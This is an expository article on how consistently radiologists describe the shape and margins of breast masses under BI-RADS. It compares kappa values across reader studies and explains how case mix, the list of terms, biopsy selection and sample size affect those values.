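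Some of those cancers may already have spread at the first examination, so the 12 percent does not measure the effect of waiting. The overall result of 1.9 percent is within the 2 percent limit, which is reassuring about category 3 as radiologists use it on average. It is less reassuring for the woman in the example, because the safety of waiting depends on whether her mass belongs in category 3, which the two readers disagree about.

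### Disagreement when cancer is present

Failing to investigate does the most harm when the woman has cancer, and radiologists seem to agree less in those cases. Two radiologists separately chose an assessment category for each of 2,616 examinations from a mobile screening program in San Francisco. Kappa was 0.46 when cancer was present and 0.56 when it was not, a statistically significant difference. Part of the difference could come from the statistic itself, because kappa depends on how often readers use each category, and they use the categories very differently for women with and without cancer. Still, the results do not support the hope that disagreement is mostly confined to harmless lesions.

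Radiologists also differ in everyday practice. At one institution, 13 breast imagers read more than 24,000 diagnostic mammograms, and the share each put in BI-RADS category 3 ranged from 8 percent to more than 19 percent, according to Radiology Business' *‘Significant variability’ found in radiologists’ BI-RADS category 3 usage rates*. Some variation was inevitable because they read different patients' mammograms, but they averaged more than 1,800 examinations each, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a twofold difference. Years of experience did not explain it either.

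The radiologists who used category 3 most tended to use categories 1 and 2 least. Much of the variation therefore seems to be in whether radiologists recommend routine screening or a six-month follow-up. An unnecessary follow-up means months of worry and another examination, but it is less serious than a wrong decision about biopsy.

### Different terms, same decision

Disagreement about margins does not always affect patients, because two readers can choose different terms, such as "indistinct" and "spiculated," and still both recommend a biopsy. Other features can also determine the decision. A dense, irregular mass that has grown since the last mammogram will go to biopsy whether or not the readers agree about its margin.

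Berg's results partly support this reply. If the readers chose to act on about half of the lesions, they would agree by chance 50 percent of the time, and the pairwise agreement of 73 to 82 percent corresponds to a kappa between 0.46 and 0.64. That is higher than the 0.37 for the full list of assessment categories, so some disagreements about the category did not affect the decision. If the readers heavily favored one choice, chance agreement was higher and the kappa values would be lower.

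A radiologist also does not have to decide from the first images. In Dutch screening, readers A and B would both have recalled the woman in the example, because the rule there is to recall solitary circumscribed masses as well as suspicious ones. Their disagreement would begin to matter only at the hospital, where she would have further imaging. Spot compression, a view taken with firmer pressure on one small area, sometimes changes how a radiologist judges the margin. AuntMinnie's *Interpretation errors* warns that a round mass can look circumscribed until spot compression reveals an indistinct or microlobulated edge, which warrants biopsy. If reader A saw a fading edge in the new view, or reader B saw a sharp one, the two would agree.

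Tomosynthesis can have a similar effect. AuntMinnie's *Tomosynthesis classifies breast lesions more accurately* describes a center where the share of diagnostic examinations that included tomosynthesis rose from 64 to 96 percent over two and a half years. "Probably benign" assessments fell from 25 to 17 percent, while negative and benign assessments rose from 66 to 76 percent. The share of biopsies in categories 4 and 5 that found cancer rose by 12 percentage points. Other things may have changed at the center over the same period, but the figures are consistent with clearer images leaving radiologists with fewer doubtful cases.

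Ultrasound adds information that a mammogram can't provide, such as whether a mass is a fluid-filled cyst. In *Suspicious Ultrasound-Occult Non-Calcified Mammographic Masses, Asymmetries, and Architectural Distortions Are Moderate Probability* (Cohen, Perry and colleagues, 2024), radiologists at the hospitals studied treated a mass with a suspicious margin as suspicious unless ultrasound showed a characteristically benign cause. A mass whose margin reader B called suspicious could therefore still be judged benign after an ultrasound.

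Ultrasound could also lead to a biopsy when a reader had described the margin as benign. *Diagnostic accuracy of digital breast tomosynthesis in combination with 2D mammography* included 258 biopsied masses. Of these, 106 looked benign on the mammogram and tomosynthesis, and radiologists sent such masses to biopsy because they looked suspicious on ultrasound. Nine of the 106 were malignant. In those nine cases, correctly describing the margin as benign-looking would not have been enough to find the cancer.

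### Disagreements that further imaging does not settle

The reply is weaker against Berg's figures than it first appears, because the kappa of 0.40 for margins and the 55 percent agreement on management both came after diagnostic evaluation. Those readers had more than the screening images and still disagreed. The study predates tomosynthesis, so readers with current equipment might do better, but extra views did not remove the disagreement in 2000.

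When a mass is otherwise unremarkable, the most serious disagreement is over whether its margin is circumscribed or indistinct. If ultrasound shows a simple cyst, neither reader needs to take further action. If it shows a solid mass with no suspicious features, the reader who called the margin circumscribed can still recommend a six-month follow-up, while the reader who called it indistinct would still recommend a biopsy because of the mammogram.

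Disagreement over whether a margin is obscured or indistinct usually matters less, since Schijf and Smithuis advise further imaging for an obscured margin. It becomes a problem when the extra images don't settle the question. A radiologist who believes normal tissue is hiding the edge may be reassured by an ultrasound that shows nothing, but a colleague who thinks the edge is indistinct should not be. Cohen and colleagues collected 126 masses that radiologists had judged suspicious and that had no definite match on ultrasound. Biopsy found cancer in 37 (29 percent).

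Even a disagreement over whether a margin is "indistinct" or "spiculated" can matter after the biopsy. A needle can miss a cancer, so radiologists check whether the tissue result fits the images. A benign result is harder to accept for a spiculated mass than for an indistinct one. Cohen and colleagues report two cancers in which radiologists had accepted a benign result as consistent with the images, although neither lesion was a mass.

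By contrast, whether a reader chose "indistinct" or "microlobulated" rarely affected the decision to biopsy, because both terms suggested a likelihood of cancer well above 2 percent. Removing "microlobulated" in 2025 should therefore raise kappa for margins without changing many decisions. But Kaplan and Aydemir note that moving lobulated contours from margin to shape can change how suspicious a mass seems. When a mass has small undulations along its edge, one reader may now report an indistinct margin, while another reports a lobulated shape and a circumscribed margin. In the series by Woods and colleagues, 28.1 percent of microlobulated masses were malignant, compared with 8 percent of masses with a lobular shape, so these readers could also disagree about whether the patient needs a biopsy.

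## The view that kappa on category labels understates agreement

Rawashdeh, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Breast lesion shape and margin evaluation*, argue that kappa understates how closely expert radiologists agree about breast masses, because it is calculated only from the few category labels the radiologists can choose from. Other researchers treat kappa as a fair measure of agreement, whether or not they think radiologists agree well enough.

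### Tracing a mass and then naming it

Rawashdeh and colleagues showed nine expert breast radiologists 40 mammographic images, each with a single lesion. Each reader traced the edge of the mass on a drawing tablet, then chose BI-RADS terms for its shape and margin. Kappa was 0.37 for shape and 0.58 for margin. Berg's readers and the two Brazilian specialists also agreed less on shape than on margin.

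A computer program then calculated elongation and compactness from each tracing. The intraclass correlation between readers was 0.82 for elongation and 0.93 for compactness. The nine readers therefore seemed to agree much more closely when they traced the masses in the 40 images than when they chose words to describe them. Rawashdeh and colleagues concluded that the BI-RADS terms for shape and margin "understate the actual level of expert radiologist agreement."

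### Elongation and compactness

Definitions of the two measures vary a little between studies. *Computerized Segmentation and Characterization of Breast Lesions in Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MR Images*, a study of breast MRI, uses these formulas:

elongation = shorter side / longer side of the smallest rectangle that encloses the outline

compactness = perimeter² / (4π × area)

Elongation is 1 for a circle and approaches 0 for a long, thin outline. Compactness is also 1 for a circle, its lowest possible value, and rises as the outline gets longer relative to the area inside it. An oval twice as long as it is wide has an elongation of 0.5 and a compactness of about 1.19. Neither number depends on the size of the mass.

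Spicules, the lines that radiate from some masses, greatly affect compactness because they add a lot of perimeter and very little area. If a round mass 10 millimeters across has twelve spicules, each 5 millimeters long and 1 millimeter wide at the base, a tracing that follows them all has a compactness of about 14.

### Similar outlines with different names

Suppose reader A traces a smooth oval 12 millimeters long and 8 millimeters wide. Reader B's tracing is the same except for a sharp point on the upper right, 1 millimeter wide and 1 millimeter high. Elongation is 0.67 for both tracings, compactness is 1.06 for A's and 1.14 for B's, and the areas differ by less than 1 percent. But a protrusion at an acute angle makes a mass irregular under the current BI-RADS definition, so A calls the mass oval and B calls it irregular. Kappa counts this as a complete disagreement, as it would if the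 two tracings looked nothing alike.

On this view, readers see nearly the same outline, and most of the disagreement arises when they have to choose one of a few labels for it. Outlines vary continuously, so when a mass is borderline between two labels, readers who see it almost identically can still choose different ones.

A rough calculation shows how much the labels alone could lower measured agreement. Suppose two readers' measurements of a set of masses follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.93, and each reader labels the masses in the upper half of their own measurements irregular and the rest oval. They will give the same label to about 88 percent of the masses. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so kappa is only 0.76. With a correlation of 0.82, kappa is 0.61.

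In this calculation, both readers use the terms correctly and divide the masses at the same point. Sorting into labels could therefore explain much of the gap between the intraclass correlations and the kappa of 0.37 for shape. The rest could come from readers separating oval from irregular masses at different points, or from their having more terms to choose from.

The argument also assumes that the outlines are similar. Close agreement on elongation and compactness does not quite establish this, because two different outlines can have the same values. The Dice coefficient measures similarity more directly. It is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so it is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly.

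In *Inter- and intra-observer variations in the delineation of lesions in mammograms* (2015), Buelow, Wiemker and colleagues had three radiologists outline 215 round lesions. The median Dice coefficient between readers was 0.85 when they placed ellipses by hand and 0.91 when a program suggested an outline as they moved the mouse. In *Mammography-Based Radiomics for Prediction of Nodal Status and Disease Burden* (2026), Chmielewski, Stando and colleagues found a median coefficient of 0.90 when two readers outlined tumors by hand on 30 mammograms.

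These figures support the assumption for most masses. However, round lesions are relatively easy to outline, and the two readers in the 2026 study worked from the same written radiology reports. The lowest coefficient in that study was 0.37, so on at least one mammogram the readers outlined very different areas.

### Why 0.93 and 0.37 are hard to compare

Even if the outlines are similar, the difference between 0.93 and 0.37 exaggerates how much agreement is lost, because kappa and the intraclass correlation are not on the same scale. Ordinary kappa counts a choice of two similar categories as complete disagreement, whereas a small difference between two measurements barely lowers an intraclass correlation.

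In an obstetric example from *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024), two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23 and were one step apart on the other 10. Cohen's kappa for these ratings works out at 0.55. For the same ratings, a weighted kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance, and so behaves much like an intraclass correlation, is 0.77.

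The intraclass correlation also rises when the lesions in the sample vary more, because it measures reliability rather than agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues define agreement as how close the readings are, and reliability as how well the readings distinguish between patients despite measurement error.

For example, suppose that differences between readers' tracings add a variance of 0.09 to compactness. If the real differences between masses have a variance of 1.21, the intraclass correlation is 1.21 / 1.30, or 0.93. In a sample of fairly smooth masses, where the readers trace equally well but the real differences have a variance of only 0.16, the correlation is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64.

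Compactness is especially prone to this effect because it is close to 1 for smooth masses and can exceed 10 for very spiky ones. A few spiky masses among the 40 could have produced a high intraclass correlation even if the readers differed noticeably on the rest. Elongation can't exceed 1, so extreme masses have less influence on it, which may be one reason its intraclass correlation was lower.

The intraclass correlation is not always high, however. In *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, two radiologists classified the mammographic appearance of 141 cancers. They agreed in 68 percent of cases on whether there was a mass, and the intraclass correlation was only 0.42. The choice of statistic alone therefore doesn't explain the high values for elongation and compactness.

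A fairer comparison would use kappa on both sides. Researchers could pick a cut-off for compactness, have a program label tracings above it "irregular" and the rest "not irregular," and calculate kappa for those labels. They could then compare it with the kappa for "irregular" when readers chose the term themselves. If the program's labels agreed much better, the problem would lie in how readers choose terms. If they agreed no better, much of the apparent loss of agreement would come from sorting masses into categories at all.

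The result would not make the original kappa values wrong. A mammography report contains the word "oval" or "irregular" but not the radiologist's tracing, so a kappa of 0.37 describes agreement on what the patient's doctor reads. The tracings are, however, a reason not to conclude from that figure that radiologists see very different shapes.

### What a tracing leaves out

The argument is much weaker for margins. A stylus draws the same line whether the edge of the mass is sharp, hidden by normal tissue or blurred, so two readers could trace identical ovals and still disagree about whether the margin is circumscribed or indistinct.

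Compactness partly reflects spiculation, since it is very high when a tracing follows the spicules. But neither compactness nor elongation can distinguish a circumscribed margin from an obscured or indistinct one. The intraclass correlations of 0.82 and 0.93 can therefore reasonably be compared with the shape kappa of 0.37, but not with the margin kappa of 0.58.

A high Dice coefficient doesn't give this view much support either, because most of the overlap comes from the interior of the mass. If two readers draw circles with the same center, one 20 millimeters across and the other 18, the coefficient is about 0.90, close to the median that Chmielewski and colleagues found. The two outlines are 1 millimeter apart all the way round. That gap matters little for shape, but it could be the whole width of the zone in which a radiologist judges whether the edge is sharp.

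Unclear margins can also make a mass's outline less certain. In *Dependence of Shape-Based Descriptors and Mass Segmentation Areas on Initial Contour Placement*, Acho and Rae (2015) had computer programs outline 90 masses twice, from different starting lines. The two results differed more for the 40 masses with obscured or ill-defined margins than for the 50 with distinct ones. If radiologists' tracings also differ more when margins are unclear, the spread between them would be a clue to how clear a margin is. Nine tracings that coincide along one side of a mass but spread apart along the other would suggest that the second side is hard to see.

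### Measuring the sharpness of an edge

To test the claim for margins, researchers would need to measure the edge itself. A program could, for example, draw short lines across the edge, at right angles to the outline, and record how quickly brightness changes along each. If brightness falls from 180 to 100 over half a millimeter, the slope is 160 units per millimeter and the edge is sharp. If the same fall takes 4 millimeters, the slope is 20 and the edge is blurred. The average slope around the mass is a measure of its sharpness, sometimes called acutance.

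Acutance alone would not settle the question, because the reader only draws the outline and the program measures the brightness. Close agreement might mean only that the readers drew their outlines in the same place. The slope in brightness also can't show why an edge is unclear, which is the difference between "obscured" and "indistinct."

A better test would have each reader mark which parts of the edge look sharp, which look hidden and which fade into the surrounding tissue. Researchers could then compare the percentage of the edge that each reader put in each category. They could also apply the BI-RADS definitions to each reader's markings to derive a margin term for each mass. If these derived terms had a much higher kappa than the terms the same readers chose directly, that would be good evidence that the usual kappa understates agreement on margins.

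No published study appears to have compared readers on the sharpness of an edge, by acutance or by markings of this kind. Researchers have measured spicules, but they have not always checked whether readers agree. Sturesdotter, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *The potential association between degree of mammographic spiculation and prognosis*, divided the area of the tumor and its spicules by the area of the tumor alone for 161 women with spiculated cancers. According to a news summary, *Spiculation ratio and breast cancer prognosis*, they did not formally assess whether different readers would get the same ratio.

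The closest evidence is in *The reliability of measuring physical characteristics of spiculated masses on mammography* (Sampat, Whitman and colleagues, 2006). Two experienced radiologists measured 21 spiculated cancers, tracing every spicule and marking its width where it met the mass. The intraclass correlation was 0.80 for the long axis of the central mass, 0.78 for the number of spicules, 0.77 for their average length and 0.56 for their average width. These values are lower than the 0.93 for compactness, even though the two radiologists had first practiced on 12 other masses and discussed their differences.

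Part of the shortfall may come from the sample, since a set of only spiculated masses is less varied than a mixed one. The drawing tool may also have contributed. In *Evaluation of stylus for radiographic image annotation* (2010), three radiologists agreed better on the width of spicules with a stylus than with a mouse.

But Sampat and colleagues also noticed that when both radiologists picked the same spicule, their measurements of it were nearly identical. The radiologists differed mainly over which structures were spicules. That disagreement arose before anyone had to choose a BI-RADS term, so the terms can't have caused it.

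An intraclass correlation can miss this kind of disagreement, because two radiologists who each count 18 spicules may have counted different ones. A companion paper by Sampat, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring Intra- and Inter-Observer Agreement in Identifying and Localizing Structures*, compared the tracings themselves on 12 images. The Dice coefficient between the two radiologists never exceeded 0.05, but it was also below 0.10 when one radiologist traced the same image twice, because thin lines a few pixels apart hardly overlap. On a measure that tolerates small shifts and equals 1 for identical tracings, the two radiologists scored between 0.35 and 0.51. On 10 of the 12 images, the repeat tracings by one radiologist matched each other better than the tracings by different radiologists did.

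## Whether kappa values from different studies can be compared

In these studies, kappa for margins ranged from 0.40 in Berg's study to 0.66 in the Brazilian one. The higher value does not necessarily mean that the Brazilian radiologists agreed better, because the studies also differed in the masses they included, the terms readers could choose from and the number of readers. Each of these can change kappa even when radiologists are equally consistent.

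Only two studies published since 2019 appear to give kappa for margins on standard mammograms. The table lists the larger one, *Diagnostic Efficacy of Synthesized 2D Digital Breast Tomosynthesis in Multi-ethnic Malaysian Population* (Ab Mumin, Rahmat and colleagues, 2019), with five earlier studies. Where a study does not list its margin terms, the table gives the number of terms in the standard list at the time. A dash marks a detail missing from the study's abstract.

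| Year | Study | Readers | Masses | BI-RADS edition | Margin terms | How cases were chosen | Kappa, shape | Kappa, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Baker, Kornguth and Floyd | 5 | Some of 60 lesions | Before 2003 | 5 | Abnormal examinations | – | 0.61–0.65 (secondhand) |
| 2000 | Berg | 5 | Some of 86 lesions | Before 2003 | 5 | Screening mammograms, many with cancer | 0.28 | 0.40 |
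| 2006 | Lazarus and colleagues | 5 | Probably 52 | 2003 | 5 | Consecutive biopsies | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2010 | Nascimento, Silva and Maciel | 2 | 115 | 2003 | 4 | Referrals for biopsy | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | Rawashdeh and colleagues | 9 | 40 | – | 5 | Images with one lesion each | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2019 | Ab Mumin and colleagues | 3 | 93 | Probably 2013 | 4, plus "not specified" | Women attending for screening or with symptoms | 0.39–0.505 | 0.36–0.68 |

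### Reader studies since 2019

Ab Mumin and colleagues studied 380 women at a Malaysian hospital, of whom 324 had come for screening and 56 because of symptoms. Only 15 of the women's 93 masses had suspicious features. The three readers each had at least six years' experience with mammograms. They could also look at tomosynthesis images, but not at ultrasound. The ranges in the table are for different pairs of readers.

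On the ordinary mammograms, reader 1 called 78 masses circumscribed, reader 2 called 62 and reader 3 called 63. These totals limit how well the readers could have agreed. Readers 1 and 2 could have matched on at most 75 masses, for a kappa of 0.54. The limit is 0.61 for readers 1 and 3, and 0.77 for readers 2 and 3, who used "circumscribed" about equally often. If the highest published value, 0.68, comes from these images, it must belong to readers 2 and 3.

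The readers also described the masses on two-dimensional images synthesized from the tomosynthesis data. Kappa between a reader's two descriptions of the margin was 0.92 for reader 1, 0.88 for reader 2 and 0.54 for reader 3. Reader 3 called nearly the same number of masses circumscribed on both sets of images (63 and 60), but a kappa of 0.54 means that about a quarter of the individual labels changed. Some of those changes may reflect real differences between the two kinds of image.

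The other recent study, *Calidad de las imágenes, la lectura y el servicio de mamografía*, assessed the quality of mammography at four imaging centers in Manizales, Colombia. Kappa for margin was 0.43 at one center, 0.06 at another and −0.2 at the other two. Kappa for shape ranged from −0.29 to 0.15. The published rates of disagreement are consistent with samples of only seven to nine masses per center. At the center with the highest kappa for margin, the readings seem to have matched on six of eight masses, and one changed label would have moved kappa by roughly 0.2, so these values are too unstable to include in the table.

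### The mix of masses

Suppose two readers label two sets of 200 masses as either circumscribed or spiculated, and agree on 170 masses (85 percent) in each set. In the first set, each reader uses the two terms equally often. In the second, each reader labels 90 percent of the masses circumscribed.

| | Terms equally common | "Circumscribed" used for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both say circumscribed | 85 | 165 |
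| Both say spiculated | 85 | 5 |
| Readers disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The readers disagree on 30 masses in both sets. Chance alone would produce 100 disagreements in the balanced set, so the readers disagree 70 percent less often than chance predicts. In the lopsided set, chance would produce only 36, so the readers have just 6 fewer disagreements, or about 17 percent. Warrens proves in *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* that, for two terms, kappa always falls as chance agreement rises if observed agreement stays the same.

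In the Malaysian study, most labels were "circumscribed," which raised the agreement expected by chance. Based on the readers' totals on the ordinary mammograms, chance agreement was between 48 and 58 percent, depending on the pair of readers. It would have been 20 percent if the five terms had been equally common.

### The dispute over low kappa with high agreement

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this property a paradox in 1990, because two readers can agree on nearly every case and still have a low kappa. They described a second paradox, in which readers who use the terms in different proportions get a higher kappa than readers who use them in similar proportions.

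Suppose two readers agree on 140 of 200 masses. If each calls 100 of the masses circumscribed, kappa is 0.40. If one calls 130 circumscribed and the other only 70, kappa rises to 0.45, although the readers now have different thresholds. Warrens, in *A Formal Proof of a Paradox Associated with Cohen's Kappa*, proved that Cohen's formula favors readers with different totals in this way. Fleiss's version pools the two readers' labels, so it gives 0.40 in both cases.

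One response is to use a different statistic. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of terms, so it ignores how often readers use each term. S is 0.70 for both sets of 200 masses in the table. Gwet's AC1 rises from 0.70 for the balanced set to 0.82 for the lopsided one.

These coefficients have their own problems. If the researchers had offered three more terms that neither reader chose, S would have risen from 0.70 to 0.81 without any change in the labels. Kappa would have stayed the same, because unused terms add nothing to chance agreement.

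Cohen suggested a different adjustment, dividing kappa by the highest value that the readers' totals allow. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of kappa-like coefficients, notes that researchers have largely forgotten this advice. The readers who called 130 and 70 masses circumscribed matched on 140, the most their totals allow, so their adjusted value is 1. This helps show that they differ only in threshold, but it would be a poor summary of agreement because they gave 60 masses different labels.

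Defenders of kappa reply that it should be low when the cases hardly vary. *Assessing the interactivity and prescriptiveness of faculty professional development workshops* (2016), an education study, calls this "a logical result" because there is too little information to tell skill from luck. In the lopsided set, at least one reader called 35 masses spiculated, but both readers did so for only 5. The 85 percent agreement comes almost entirely from the common label, so it shows little about whether the readers can recognize the rare one.

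A similar pattern appears in real data. In *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, two radiologists assessed 141 cancers. For 84 percent of them, they agreed on whether there was a circumscribed or lobulated mass, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.29. In 112 of these 118 agreements, both saw no such mass. They agreed less often on whether there was a spiculated mass, for 70 percent of the cancers, yet the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

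The defense is persuasive as an account of what kappa measures. A radiologist who labels every mass "circumscribed" would often agree with colleagues in a screening clinic but would be of no use to the patients with cancer. But on this account, kappa depends on the cases as well as the readers, so it can differ greatly between two studies with different shares of circumscribed masses, even if their readers are equally good.

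### The list of terms

Kappa also depends on the list of terms. Because the overall value is a weighted average of the term-by-term values, it shifts with how often readers use each term. For Fleiss's pooled kappa, the formula is:

pooled kappa = sum of [p(1 − p) × kappa for the term] / sum of [p(1 − p)]

Here p is a term's share of all the labels, and both sums run over every term in the list. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average*, proves the result for two readers, and the same algebra works for more.

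The weights come from the two-way comparison behind each term's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes as "selected" against "not selected." Chance agreement in that comparison is p² + (1 − p)², so chance disagreement is 2p(1 − p). Each disagreement between two terms appears in two of the comparisons, once for each term, so adding up the comparisons counts it twice and the 2s cancel.

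A term that makes up half the labels has a weight of 0.25, and a term that makes up 5 percent has a weight of about 0.05. The common terms therefore largely determine the overall value. The next table shows two invented studies that have the same reader agreement on each term but use different masses.

| Margin term | Kappa for the term | Share of labels, study 1 | Share of labels, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
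| Circumscribed | 0.65 | 40% | 20% |
| Obscured | 0.30 | 5% | 25% |
| Indistinct | 0.40 | 15% | 35% |
| Microlobulated | 0.35 | 5% | 10% |
| Spiculated | 0.70 | 35% | 10% |
| **Pooled kappa** | | **0.58** | **0.46** |

The gap of 0.12 is as large as many of the differences between published values, and it comes entirely from how often the readers needed the difficult terms.

Merging terms changes kappa too. Warrens (2010) proves in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that in almost any table with three or more categories, merging one pair raises kappa and merging another lowers it. In one example, mothers and fathers chose among three descriptions of their oldest child's personality, and kappa was 0.492. Merging the first two descriptions lowers it to 0.308, while the other two mergers raise it to 0.524 and 0.560.

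Merging can change kappa more when there are more categories to merge. Warrens also uses a table that sorts the occupations of 3,500 British fathers and sons into five levels, with a kappa of 0.182. Merging levels one after another can raise kappa for the same data to 0.406 or lower it to −0.282.

Whether merging two terms raises or lowers kappa depends on how often readers confuse them, compared with how often they would by chance. In the example of 100 masses labeled circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated, readers A and B had a kappa of 0.59. They disagreed on 27 masses, which is 41 percent of the number expected by chance. They split between "circumscribed" and "indistinct" on 15 masses, which is 54 percent of the 28 expected for that pair. Because 54 percent is higher than 41 percent, merging those two terms raises kappa to 0.68. They split between "circumscribed" and "spiculated" on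 only one mass, against 20 expected, so merging those terms would lower kappa to 0.43.

*A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends the result to studies with more than two readers. Switching to S does not avoid the problem. According to *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012), there is always at least one merger of categories that raises S.

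In 2025, BI-RADS in effect merged "microlobulated" with "indistinct." Whether this raises kappa depends on how often readers confused the two terms, and no published table of margin labels seems to show that. The Brazilian study's list did not include "obscured," which may also have affected its kappa.

### Masses that went to biopsy

When a study includes only biopsied masses, radiologists use the margin terms more evenly, which tends to raise kappa, but the study also excludes many easy cases, which tends to lower it.

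The second effect can be much larger than the first. Suppose two readers label 1,000 consecutive masses as circumscribed or not. They both call 800 plainly harmless masses circumscribed and 50 plainly spiculated masses not circumscribed. Of the other 150, which are doubtful, they agree on 90, calling half of them circumscribed and half not, and disagree on 60. Over the whole series they agree on 94 percent, and kappa is 0.73.

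Suppose only the doubtful and spiculated masses go to biopsy. A study of those 200 masses would find 70 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.36, even though neither reader has changed any labels. The more lopsided set has the higher kappa here, unlike in the earlier example, because all its additional circumscribed masses were easy. Nobody can tell whether a biopsy study's kappa is too high or too low for everyday practice without knowing which masses the study left out.

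Restricting a sample to cancers, or to benign lesions, also makes it less varied. Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon*, tested three radiologists on contrast-enhanced mammography, in which an injected dye highlights areas with a rich blood supply. Their results illustrate the effect, though the values are not comparable with those for standard mammograms. Kappa for margin was 0.527 for benign lesions, 0.531 for malignant ones and 0.566 for all the lesions together. The combined value is higher because it includes the differences between benign and malignant lesions, which readers find easier to see than differences within either group.

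### Lesions marked in advance

Researchers can mark the mass they want described or let readers decide whether there is one. Radiologists often disagree about whether a mass is present. When ten academic radiologists read 250 suspicious diagnostic mammograms, kappa for this judgment was 0.67.

If readers can decide that there is no mass, some masses may lack a margin label from one or more readers. Researchers can drop any mass that a reader did not report, but that leaves the more conspicuous masses and probably raises kappa. They can instead treat "no mass" as another label, but then kappa for margins partly measures agreement on whether a mass is present.

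Zarcaro and colleagues told readers which part of the breast to look at but let them choose the type of lesion, and they seem to have counted "no mass" as a label. Their overall kappa for shape was 0.523, while the values for oval, round and irregular were 0.392, 0.494 and 0.375. An overall kappa is a weighted average of the values for each label and can't be higher than all of them, so the calculation must have included something else. The readers agreed well on which lesions were masses, with a kappa of 0.733, so a "no mass" label for the other lesions would explain the higher overall value. The margin kappa of 0.566 probably includes the same label. A study that marks every mass in advance would not have its kappa raised in this way.

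### Sampling error

The studies in the table are also small. A common approximation for the standard error of kappa with two readers is

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of masses] / (1 − chance agreement)

About 95 percent of the time, the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For readers A and B, with observed agreement of 0.73, chance agreement of 0.345 and a kappa of 0.59, the formula gives these ranges:

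| Number of masses | Approximate 95% range for a kappa of 0.59 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.38 to 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.42 to 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.72 |

With 40 masses, the plausible range for kappa runs from "fair" to the top of "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Even if two studies each had 100 masses, sampling error could plausibly explain a difference of less than about 0.19 between their kappa values.

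Published intervals are similarly wide. *An investigation of tomosynthesis on the diagnostic efficacy of spot compression mammography* reports a kappa of 0.698 for two readers' final assessments of 122 masses, with a 95 percent interval from 0.601 to 0.795. For the 141 lobular cancers, the correlation for spiculated masses was 0.41, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.59.

The error in kappa is larger when readers use one term much more often than the other. In the example of 200 masses with 85 percent agreement, the range for kappa is 0.60 to 0.80 when the terms are equally common, but −0.11 to 0.44 when readers use one term for 90 percent of the masses. The second estimate depends mostly on the few masses that at least one reader called spiculated.

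AgreeStat, a vendor of software for agreement statistics, considers the extreme case in a blog post. For two readers, the largest possible standard error of Fleiss's kappa never falls below about 0.31, however many cases a study has, because a sample can always be so lopsided that a handful of cases determine the result. If the mix of cases stays the same, though, a larger sample makes kappa more precise.

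Adding readers only partly makes up for having few masses. Five readers who describe the same 52 masses produce 260 labels, but if those masses are unusually hard to describe, that affects all five readers. More readers do give a better idea of how far radiologists in general agree, because a single pair, such as the two Brazilian specialists, may be unusually well matched.

### Which differences can be interpreted

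The difference between 0.48 in the 2006 study and 0.58 in Rawashdeh's is well within sampling error, so it is not evidence that agreement among radiologists improved between 2006 and 2018. The values from 1996 are also not evidence that agreement had worsened before 2006.

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap between Berg's kappa of 0.40 and the Brazilian study's 0.66. Differences in the number of readers, the list of terms and the choice of cases could all have contributed, so the gap is weak evidence that the Brazilian radiologists were more consistent.

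Comparisons within a study are safer, because the readers and masses are the same. In the four studies with one kappa for margin and one for shape, the kappa for margin was never lower. This suggests that radiologists agree on margins at least as well as on shapes. The size of the difference is less informative, because readers use the shape terms and the margin terms in different proportions, and confusion between "oval" and "round" can lower kappa for shape considerably.

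The Malaysian results are the clearest reason not to rank the studies by kappa. Three radiologists at one hospital described the same 93 masses using the same list of terms, and kappa for margins varied from 0.36 to 0.68 depending on which two radiologists were compared. That range is wider than the range across all the other studies in the table.

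## Where disagreement about margins comes from and what reduces it

The three Malaysian radiologists looked at the same masses and chose from the same terms, so differences between studies can't explain why they disagreed. Radiologists can disagree because normal tissue hides part of an edge, the BI-RADS terms fit some edges badly, they apply the terms differently, or a view or an earlier mammogram is missing. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer images can uncover a hidden edge, but they won't help two radiologists agree if they understand "indistinct" differently.

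### Tissue that hides the edge

Obscured and indistinct margins can look much the same on an ordinary mammogram. A pale patch at the edge of a mass may be overlapping tissue, which points to an obscured margin, or the mass itself fading out, which makes the margin indistinct.

Overlapping tissue can also hide a whole mass. In one series of 555 well-circumscribed masses that radiologists found on tomosynthesis, the ordinary mammogram looked negative for 231 (42 percent).

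Readers may disagree about whether there is a mass at all. In *Inter-reader Variability in the Use of BI-RADS Descriptors for Suspicious Findings*, Lee and colleagues (2017) had ten academic radiologists at five medical centers read 250 diagnostic mammograms that had already led to biopsy. Kappa was 0.67 for the presence of a mass (95 percent interval 0.65 to 0.69), 0.82 for calcifications, and 0.21 for a focal asymmetry, a patch of tissue that shows on two views but lacks the outward-curving border of a mass.

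A reader who can't make out that border may report an asymmetry, which has no margin to describe. Lee and colleagues did not ask for margin terms, so their study can't show how often this happens.

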